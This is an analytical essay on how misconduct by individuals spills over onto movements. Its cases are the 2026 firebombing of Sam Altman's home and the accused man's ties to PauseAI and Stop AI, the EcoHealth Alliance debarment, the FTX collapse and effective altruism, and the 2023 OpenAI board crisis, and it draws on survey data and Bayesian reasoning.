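PauseAI and Stop AI, two groups that campaign against advanced AI, faced similar suspicion in 2026. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems and rejects breaking the law. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024 to pursue civil disobedience. Some of Stop AI's protests at OpenAI led to arrests.

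In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. On 21 November callers told the police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and "murder people", and the company told its staff there to shelter in place. No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so he had not publicly answered the allegations.

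Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the scene.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, as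 well as attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026).

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in the state court on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and denied that he had wanted to hurt anyone. Ward also accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case into an attempted murder", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. By July Ward was saying that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. On 8 July the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

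The explanation the public accepts will affect how far the blame spreads. US Attorney Craig Missakian said that prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. That label would encourage people to ask who else shares the cause. If the public instead attributes the attack to psychosis, observers would learn little about anyone else who worries about AI, because psychosis is a fact about one man, much like the drunkenness and the grudge in the valley example.

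It is also unclear whether the attacker acted alone. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout for him, and they thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The call is very weak evidence of a plot. But if police did find an accomplice from one of the campaign groups, those groups would find it much harder to describe the attack as the act of an outsider.

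Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near Altman's home. At the time, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone had targeted him. Headlines about "attacks" on the home nevertheless made the firebombing look like part of a campaign. One such article, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026), also reported that there was no clear trend of AI-related violence.

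### The accused man's links to PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama had used the public online forums of both groups. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators considered one ambiguous and warned him. One message from December 2025 read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that he had never gone further towards volunteering.

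Stop AI says that several months before the attack, he introduced himself on its forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After getting a firm yes, he stopped posting there.

These accounts come from the two groups themselves, which had good reason to play down the connection. But investigators can easily check the number of messages, and PauseAI volunteered an awkward detail. It says a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack, as happens whenever it bans someone, and stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them. The strongest claim that he belonged to the peaceful movement came from his lawyer, who said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI.

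The forum posts are weaker evidence against the groups than they may seem. Someone who is preoccupied with AI and human extinction will probably look for places to discuss it, whether or not those places make people more violent. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that PauseAI's forum pushes some of its users towards violence. If it does, there might be a 90 per cent chance that an attacker with these beliefs had posted there. If it doesn't, the chance might still be 60 per cent. After learning about the posts, the observer should think:

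(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

With these invented numbers, the observer's suspicion rises only from 20 to 27 per cent because the posts would be unsurprising either way. Messages in which other users encouraged violence would raise it much more, as would proof that organisers knew what he was planning.

The main difference from Earth First! is that Foreman had published instructions for the act that people blamed on his group, whereas PauseAI's rules forbid violence and Stop AI told Moreno-Gama that even talking about it would get him banned. But the evidence linking him to the two groups' forums is much better than any linking the Cloverdale spike to Earth First!. Audiences will therefore find more to blame in 1987 if they consider what the group encouraged people to do, but those looking only for a connection will find one in 2026.

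### The dispute over responsibility

Some commentators blame the groups even while accepting that they never encouraged violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that young and anxious followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence." She pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky's repeated predictions of extinction and to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore stresses how little time may be left. She thought the Stop AI threats should have been a warning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was blunter, writing that "doomers" should consider what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

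The court papers give Weiss-Blatt's argument some support. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the document police say they found on Moreno-Gama warned of "our impending extinction". If he wrote it, he explained himself at least partly by that fear. His phrase about midnight also resembles the title of the documentary *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, but people have talked about minutes to midnight since atomic scientists created the Doomsday Clock in 1947.

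Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, thinks it is too easy to lump together everyone who warns about AI. He told Goldman that groups that want regulation or a pause are clearly different from those that want to destroy technology by force. He also thinks that ignoring people's worries can make violence more likely. In his account, the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

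Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a million people take warnings of extinction seriously, and the warnings raise each person's yearly chance of committing an attack from one in ten million to one in a million. The expected number of attacks then rises from 0.1 to 1 a year, so Weiss-Blatt would be right that the rhetoric matters. Lubrano would also be right, because 999,999 of the million would still be harmless in a typical year, and the police could infer almost nothing from a person's support for a pause.

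Weiss-Blatt's theory is the more dangerous of the two for the movement's reputation, though, because behaving well does little to protect a group against it. Under that theory, a university researcher who calmly publishes a high estimate of extinction risk is also partly responsible.

If the theory is right, it also applies to AI companies, whose leaders have given similar warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* criticises Altman on different grounds. He had asked people to work through the democratic process, but OpenAI had lobbied against a proposed Californian AI safety law. Platformer argues that people are less likely to turn to violence if they believe laws can restrain AI companies. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that enthusiasts can also drive people to desperation by describing disruptive AI as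 inevitable.

OpenAI did not publicly blame the safety movement. Its spokesperson told The Washington Post, in an article the Inquirer carried, that there was "no place in our democracy for violence against anyone", whichever side of the debate they were on. In a blog post on the day of the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also responded in the post to a critical New Yorker profile of him, calling it "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. A week after the attack, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said AI companies themselves needed to get much better at talking about AI, according to Angelo (2026), *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*.

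Research on whether frightening talk about AI causes violence is at an early stage. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This could be because fear makes people more tolerant of violence, or because people already angry with the powerful both fear technology and approve of violence. Most people who say in a survey that they support violence never commit any.

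Other evidence suggests that extinction talk is at most one cause among several. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city council member who had backed a local data center. Gibson said a note under his doormat read "No data centers", although the police had not confirmed a motive. People can oppose a nearby data center without holding any belief about superintelligence. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that threats and violence against public figures have become more common across American politics, a trend that needs an explanation unrelated to AI.

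Campaigners also argue that their groups reduce violence. PauseAI says that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. The claim is hard to test because nobody can count the attacks a movement has prevented. Moreno-Gama's exchange with Stop AI could support either side, since the group's rule may have kept talk of violence off the forum but also meant that he left a place where someone might have talked him out of it. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, accepted part of the criticism but not the blame. He told the Post that some people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so the movement has to work actively against radicalisation.

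### The effect on AI safety groups

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the attack harmed uninvolved groups. Journalists began asking Elmore about it while she was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she said she felt "smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. Elmore's group and Stop AI had both quickly condemned it, as had the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder. But we can't tell from a few interviews and a hostile post by a White House adviser how many people changed their minds.

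No published poll or experiment seems to have measured whether the attack changed trust in AI safety groups. The closest evidence is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey in which 1,007 likely American voters had to choose between pairs of policies. It took place on 10 and 11 June, two months after the attack.

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
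| Mandatory AI safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centers, or data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centers, or data centers with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

In a separate question, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The attack did not destroy public support for regulating AI. But trust in PauseAI could have halved without changing the survey's results, which concern policies and worries about AI rather than the organisations that campaign on them. A voter can want strict rules and still think that the people who protest for them are dangerous. As we saw with climate protests, support for a movement can fall much further than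 concern about its cause.

A single survey also cannot show whether support changed. The 78 per cent of voters who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation in June would represent a loss of support if the figure in March had been 85 per cent, but a gain if it had been 70 per cent. Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to the attack, because Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in the same month over its hacking ability. That could easily have made voters more worried about AI and hidden a loss of support caused by the firebombing.

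Comparing the results with another pollster's earlier figures would not solve this, because the answers depend heavily on the choices offered. Support for banning local data centers was 19 points lower when the alternative included AI rules. Voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI, which is close to what PauseAI wants, was 63 per cent when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21 per cent when they could choose mandatory standards. These gaps are larger than any effect we would expect from news of one attack.

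The AI Policy Institute is not neutral either. It chose the questions and presents the results as evidence of a majority for AI safety, which helps the movement whose reputation is in doubt. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the institute published its full question wording and says that most of the policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it. But it has more reason to ask voters about popular policies than about unpopular campaigners.

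A better study would ask about trust in PauseAI, Stop AI, university researchers and "the AI safety movement" separately, since the Barschel experiment suggests that people may judge a broad category differently from a named group. Researchers could still run a useful experiment now by randomly choosing who reads about the firebombing and telling only some of those readers about the forum posts. That experiment could not show what people thought in March 2026, which would require a poll that asked the same questions before the attack. With samples like the AI Policy Institute's, which has a margin of error of 4.2 points, a change of less than about six points between two polls could be due to chance.

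## Failures by insiders at EcoHealth Alliance, FTX and OpenAI

The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted on two groups' forums, and both groups could truthfully say that he held no position with them. A movement can't disown an insider as easily, because its other groups may have spent the insider's money, trained them or recommended them for a job.

Suppose the treasurer of Dam Alarm steals from the group. The treasurer used to work for the Valley Institute, whose director provided a reference for the Dam Alarm job, and also ran a small fund that supplied a third of River Watch's budget. Most residents learn only that a protest group's treasurer stole from it. The grants officer at the county's foundation also knows about the reference and the fund, and may wonder whether the Institute's director is a poor judge of people and whether River Watch ever asked where its money came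 from.

River Watch loses a third of its income even if everybody still admires it. This loss is financial, and reputational spillover begins only if the foundation then has doubts and cuts its grant too. People who describe the damage from a scandal often add the two together, although a donor who still trusts a group can replace the money it lost.

Knowing who had ties to whom can also remove suspicion. An officer who knows that a fourth group never dealt with the treasurer has no reason to suspect it, while a resident who knows the group only as "dam people" might. We should therefore expect elites to react more strongly than the public where the ties are real and close, and less strongly where they are imaginary. This is compatible with the finding that elites and ordinary citizens mostly respond alike in experiments, because an experimenter gives both the same facts.

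### The case against EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance was an American nonprofit that aimed to prevent pandemics by studying how viruses pass from animals to people. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gave it a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses. Some of the money went to a partner, the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

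The plans included building hybrid viruses. In 2016, NIH asked whether this broke a government pause on funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to be dangerous. NIH agreed to continue on the condition that, if a hybrid grew more than "1 log" (ten times) better than its parent strain, EcoHealth would stop the experiments with it and tell NIH.

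EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due at the end of September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. NIH's reviewers thought that one experiment in it might have exceeded the tenfold limit. EcoHealth answered that it had already described the same experiment a year earlier, but the reviewers compared the two reports and thought the experiments were probably different. NIH twice asked for the laboratory notebooks, which could have settled the question. EcoHealth forwarded the requests to Wuhan, but NIH never received the notebooks.

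The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent, suspended EcoHealth from federal funding on 15 May 2024. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024) lists four failures: EcoHealth had not properly monitored virus growth in Wuhan, had not told NIH about the apparent breach, had not supplied the records and had not filed its report on time.

By the time HHS imposed a full ban in January 2025, the dispute was largely about honesty. EcoHealth had blamed the late report on being locked out of NIH's online system. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the system's logs showed no lockout, and EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days while the report was outstanding. In a 2021 email, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had instead attributed the delay to staff assuming they no longer needed to file the report once NIH renewed the grant.

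EcoHealth dismissed Daszak on 6 January 2025, offered to accept an independent monitor and promised to do no more work on recombinant viruses. The HHS official in charge wrote that these changes "came too late, so I do not believe in their authenticity". The ban, called a debarment, lasts five years from the suspension, until 14 May 2029, although the usual limit is three years.

NIH accidentally left the tenfold condition out of its 2017 award notice, and an official audit in 2023 faulted both NIH's and EcoHealth's monitoring. Reviewers concluded only that the experiment had possibly exceeded the limit. But EcoHealth was responsible for its partner's records and couldn't produce them, which is a serious failure whatever the notebooks contained.

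### The separate dispute over Covid-19

The four grounds did not include causing the Covid-19 pandemic, either by EcoHealth or by the laboratory in Wuhan. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus reached people through wild animals sold at a market or through a laboratory accident. NIH said in 2021 that the viruses EcoHealth had reported under this grant were too genetically different to have become the one that causes Covid-19. That rules out the known experiments as the source, but it doesn't show what else the Wuhan laboratory held.

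Democrats on the House subcommittee that investigated the matter concluded that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic but that its professional conduct was questionable. Other politicians linked the ban to the pandemic's origin. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana called the ban "justice", complained that Daszak had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan and added "we know how it all turned out" (Office of Senator Kennedy, *Kennedy welcomes debarment of doctor who facilitated gain-of-function research in Wuhan*). People who accept his account will mistake a ban for bad record-keeping for an official finding of responsibility for millions of deaths.

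Mixing the two accusations matters for reputational spillover because they have different implications for other researchers. A late report and missing notebooks suggest that EcoHealth was badly run. If a charity that set out to prevent pandemics had caused one, people would have reason to fear the whole field, including its best-run laboratories.

### From one charity to pandemic research

At first officials punished only the two organisations involved. In September 2023 HHS banned the Wuhan laboratory from federal funding for ten years, and eight months later it suspended EcoHealth. EcoHealth had three active NIH grants worth $2.6 million, according to Axios' *HHS cuts off funds to COVID research nonprofit* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that both Republicans and Democrats welcomed the suspension. Scientists were more divided. Lenharo (2024) found in *US halts funding to controversial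 virus-hunting group* that some considered the decision fair while others feared it would weaken the monitoring of new viruses.

NIH continued to fund a network of ten Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases, one of which EcoHealth had run, and planned to renew it in 2025. That changed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. In May, the agency told grantees that the network was "unsafe for Americans", according to STAT's *NIH cuts weakened network primed to respond to outbreaks like Ebola*. SafetyNews New Zealand's *Pandemic vaccine research canned* (2025) reports that one centre received a stop-work order on 5 June.

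The University of Washington's centre was among those that closed. Its partners included laboratories in Pakistan, Brazil, Senegal and South Africa, according to GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research. Another centre had studied Ebola and Lassa virus in West Africa. WIRED's *These Researchers Would Be in Africa Fighting Ebola* links the closures to EcoHealth and reports that the White House also cited EcoHealth's Wuhan connection as a reason for dissolving the US Agency for International Development. An HHS spokesperson told the magazine that NIH would make new awards under the programme in the 2026 financial year. HHS banned EcoHealth for five years under Joe Biden, three days before his administration left office. WIRED wrongly reports that the ban was permanent and imposed under Trump.

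That date suggests that EcoHealth's misconduct explains the loss of its own grants far better than it explains the closure of the network. The Biden officials who assembled the case against EcoHealth knew its details as well as anyone, and they left the other nine centres open. The published findings about EcoHealth were much the same in June 2025 as in January, and the main change was in who was judging them.

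On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It stopped federal funding for such work in countries such as China and Iran and paused it in the United States until officials could write a stricter policy. In the order, Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. A fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), named EcoHealth's work with the Wuhan laboratory as an example of what the order would prevent and described a laboratory accident as the likely cause of Covid-19.

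Laboratories would have faced stricter oversight under either president, because Biden's officials had already written tighter rules. These were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The new policy was due within 120 days but came out more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that is likely to produce any of seven results and could also do significant harm to society. The seven include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that only might produce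 such a result must first go to an independent review body.

Several of the rules seem to address EcoHealth's failures. Researchers who get an unexpectedly dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report one, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies may not fund work in "countries of concern", and must check that laboratories in other foreign countries meet American safety standards. Each rule also had other causes, but the EcoHealth case gave officials a convenient list of things that had gone wrong.

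Much of the harm now falls on researchers with no connection to EcoHealth. About 40 projects that agencies had paused since 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd priority for a policy aimed at catastrophes. In the article, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the policy would deter all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, also objected. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

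EcoHealth's failure weakened the groups that look for new viruses in the wild but helped those who wanted tighter rules on laboratories. Some people who worry about pandemics had warned for years that laboratories might start one, and for them the affair supported the warning. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had long wanted stricter control of such experiments, although he told the same Chinese publication that the new rules might turn out too loose or too strict. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* also gave the 2025 order a mixed review.

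Hostility to the field also came before most of the evidence of misconduct. NIH first cancelled EcoHealth's grant in April 2020, during the argument over whether the Wuhan laboratory had released the virus and more than a year before anyone at NIH saw the late report. The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research* reported that scientists who collect or alter dangerous viruses were losing funding, and blamed the dispute over Covid-19. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* attributes much of the 2025 assault on American science to unproven claims about the pandemic's origin. If that is right, the closures would probably have happened even if EcoHealth had filed every report on time, though its opponents would have had a weaker argument.

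### Sam Bankman-Fried and effective altruism

Effective altruism had far fewer enemies when its best-known donor turned out to be a fraudster. Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill, who suggested he might do the most good by earning a fortune and giving it away. He became a trader, briefly worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and recruited other effective altruists to his own trading firm, Alameda Research. In 2019 he started FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

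In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the company couldn't pay because Alameda had been using it. About $8 billion was missing. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Anyone who wanted to connect Bankman-Fried's crime with effective altruism could point to his views on risk. Effective altruists often compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so ten rounds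 raise it by about 22 per cent. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840.

Someone who runs a company that way will eventually lose other people's money, so people had some reason to suspect the philosophy. But most effective altruists reject that kind of gamble, and MacAskill had argued in print against breaking ordinary moral rules for the sake of a good outcome. Many people in the cryptocurrency business have also committed fraud without any philosophical motive.

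The leaders' judgement was harder to defend. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that some of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had warned several prominent effective altruists about his conduct years earlier. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the movement's umbrella charity, found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. If both accounts are true, the leaders were innocent of the crime but had lent their reputations to a man whom some former colleagues distrusted.

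### Money that AI safety groups lost

FTX's collapse cost AI safety groups money before it could damage their reputation. Bankman-Fried's charitable arm launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to reduce threats to humanity's long-term future, including advanced AI. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and had committed about $160 million by September. On 10 November its whole staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably leave many promised grants unpaid.

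Groups that had already received FTX grants also risked having to repay them, even if they had spent the money, because administrators in a bankruptcy can try to recover payments the company made before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, decided to return $1.25 million. The administrators went to court for records of $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. Effective Ventures eventually agreed to pay about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

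Even money from other sources became scarcer for a while. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how to respond to a sudden shortage of funding. It could have done this without distrusting the groups it turned away. If two donors each give a field $100 million and one disappears, the other has to refuse some good projects or spend its savings faster.

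Coefficient Giving gave AI safety $400 million in 2025, which suggests that most of the financial damage did not come from a bad reputation. This is weak evidence about donors in general, because Coefficient Giving knew the field well and its main backers had supported effective altruism for years. Such figures also leave out rich people who might have become donors but quietly decided against it.

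### Surveys after the FTX collapse

Most of the public couldn't blame effective altruism for FTX because they had never heard of it. In a survey Rethink Priorities ran in early 2025, 12 per cent of American adults said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism, only 1 to 2 per cent could do so even roughly.

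Far more people, 16 per cent, had heard of FTX. Even if everyone who understood effective altruism had also heard of FTX, at least seven in eight people who had heard of FTX would not have known what effective altruism was. They could be angry at Bankman-Fried or cryptocurrency, but they had no reason to connect FTX with a group of charities.

Among the few who did know effective altruism, the ones who had also heard of FTX rated it lower.

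| People who could explain effective altruism | Average rating if aware of FTX | Average rating if not aware of FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| At least roughly | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, but they are based on answers from perhaps 50 to 100 people. The comparison also can't show that FTX caused the lower ratings, because people who follow business news are more likely to know about FTX and may already have been more sceptical of effective altruism. Polls taken shortly before and after the collapse found no worsening in attitudes among Americans who knew of the movement, but these polls also included very few such people.

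Effective altruism remained fairly popular in 2025. Of the people who knew of it, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 per cent negatively. When Rethink Priorities described the movement's main ideas to people who hadn't heard of it, 57 per cent reacted positively and 7 per cent negatively. These reactions were slightly worse than in 2024, with the largest falls among Republicans, older people and the less educated. FTX probably didn't cause the decline, since its collapse was already two years old and public awareness of it was falling.

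People inside the movement reacted much more strongly. An annual survey of effective altruists was already under way when FTX failed, so researchers could compare answers from before and after. Satisfaction with the community fell by 0.5 to 1 point out of ten, and about half of those asked said the crisis had made them concerned about the movement's main organisations or their leaders. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers surveyed the community again in December 2023 and January 2024 and found that satisfaction had declined. Members had other complaints by then, so FTX may not explain all of the decline.

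Outside elites probably fall between members and the public. Rethink Priorities found that people who were richer, more educated or had attended top universities were more likely to have heard of effective altruism. Future officials, journalists and foundation staff are unusually likely to come from these groups. A scandal could therefore reach most of the people a small movement needs to persuade, even if it barely changes national polls.

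Britain's charity regulator opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures within weeks of FTX's collapse, but said it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees. Regulators know which charities depend on which donors, and their job includes investigating those ties.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

A year after FTX failed, commentators blamed effective altruism for a crisis at OpenAI. A nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty not to investors but to OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. In November 2023 the board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

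On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

The board appointed one interim chief executive on Friday and another, Emmett Shear, on Sunday. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever was among them, and said he regretted his part in the firing. By Wednesday Altman had a deal to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

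Commentators linked the crisis to effective altruism without waiting for an explanation. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures. Within days the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for endangering the benefits of AI. *The Wall Street Journal* published a long article on how the movement's beliefs had fuelled the crisis. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, told the news site Semafor that the episode showed how fragile voluntary schemes of this kind were.

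### Whether concern about safety motivated the board

Most of the evidence suggests that the directors did not act because they thought a new model was dangerous and wanted to slow the company down, which is what people may mean when they say that the board acted over safety. Shear, whom the same directors had just appointed, wrote on 20 November that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". A law firm later interviewed dozens of people and concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's new leadership commissioned that review and published only a summary, so it is not decisive, but other accounts support its conclusion.

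Sutskever's testimony is especially useful because he helped lead the firing and then changed sides. Under oath in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer. Sutskever said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year.

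Safety did matter, though less directly. In a 2024 interview Toner said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. Altman had by then apologised for how he had handled a dispute with a former director, without accepting the wider accusations. On her account, the directors dismissed Altman because they distrusted him, and their distrust was more serious because their job was to oversee a possibly dangerous technology.

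The votes are also hard to explain by effective altruism alone. The decision needed four of the board's six votes, and only Toner and McCauley had close ties to the movement, so they depended on D'Angelo and Sutskever. The movement's ideas may have made Toner and McCauley readier to act, but directors who don't share those ideas also fire chief executives they consider dishonest.

### How a mistaken explanation can still cause harm

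A mistaken account of the board's motives can still cause spillover, since observers act on what they believe. Investors also relied on a false theory when they marked down honest Chinese companies after American firms misbehaved, and those companies' shares still fell. A technology investor who wrongly thinks that effective altruists tried to destroy OpenAI over a philosophical disagreement may refuse to put one on a company's board.

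The directors' silence made the mistake more likely. They might have written their single sentence about candour whether Altman had lied about company business, hidden a safety problem or merely lost an argument, so readers had to choose between these explanations using what they already knew about the directors. For people in the technology industry, that often included FTX and the links to effective altruism. Attribution theory, the study of how people assign causes to behaviour, would lead us to expect this when an action has no clear explanation.

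Shear issued his denial three days after the firing, and the *Journal* published its article two days later. Because the board had hired Shear, his correction may have sounded self-serving. The more authoritative review came in March 2024, after most people had moved on.

Some of the damage did not depend on people mistaking the board's motive. The board failed to prepare the staff or Microsoft for the firing, couldn't or wouldn't explain its decision, and within five days had to reinstate the CEO it had fired. A founder who knew the true motive could reasonably conclude that directors chosen for their concern about AI were poor at running a company. The failure also weakened the idea that a nonprofit board could restrain an AI company against the wishes of its investors and employees. This hurt AI safety advocates who had relied on that idea, even if nobody blamed them personally.

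It is unclear how much of the reaction came from the false explanation and how much from the incompetence. An experiment could separate the two by telling all participants about the failed firing and telling only a random subset that safety concerns were behind it. No published study seems to have done this.

### Public and elite reactions compared

| | EcoHealth Alliance | FTX | OpenAI board |
|---|---|---|---|
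| Who connected the offender with other groups | Congress, the White House and scientists | Effective altruists, regulators and some journalists | Investors, technology journalists and AI safety funders |
| Direct loss | EcoHealth's grants | Promised grants and money that groups had to repay | Three board seats |
| Probable spillover | Part of the cost of closed centres and tighter rules | Lower trust among members and some informed outsiders | Suspicion of directors with ties to effective altruism |
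| Hostility beforehand | Strong from 2020 | Limited | Growing |

In each case, many more people noticed the event than its connection to the movement. Rethink Priorities found that in early 2025, more than a year after the OpenAI crisis, 62 per cent of American adults had heard of OpenAI and 18 per cent had heard of Altman, but only 1 to 2 per cent could say what effective altruism was. Someone who followed the OpenAI story on television every day might remember it as a quarrel between a famous executive and his board.

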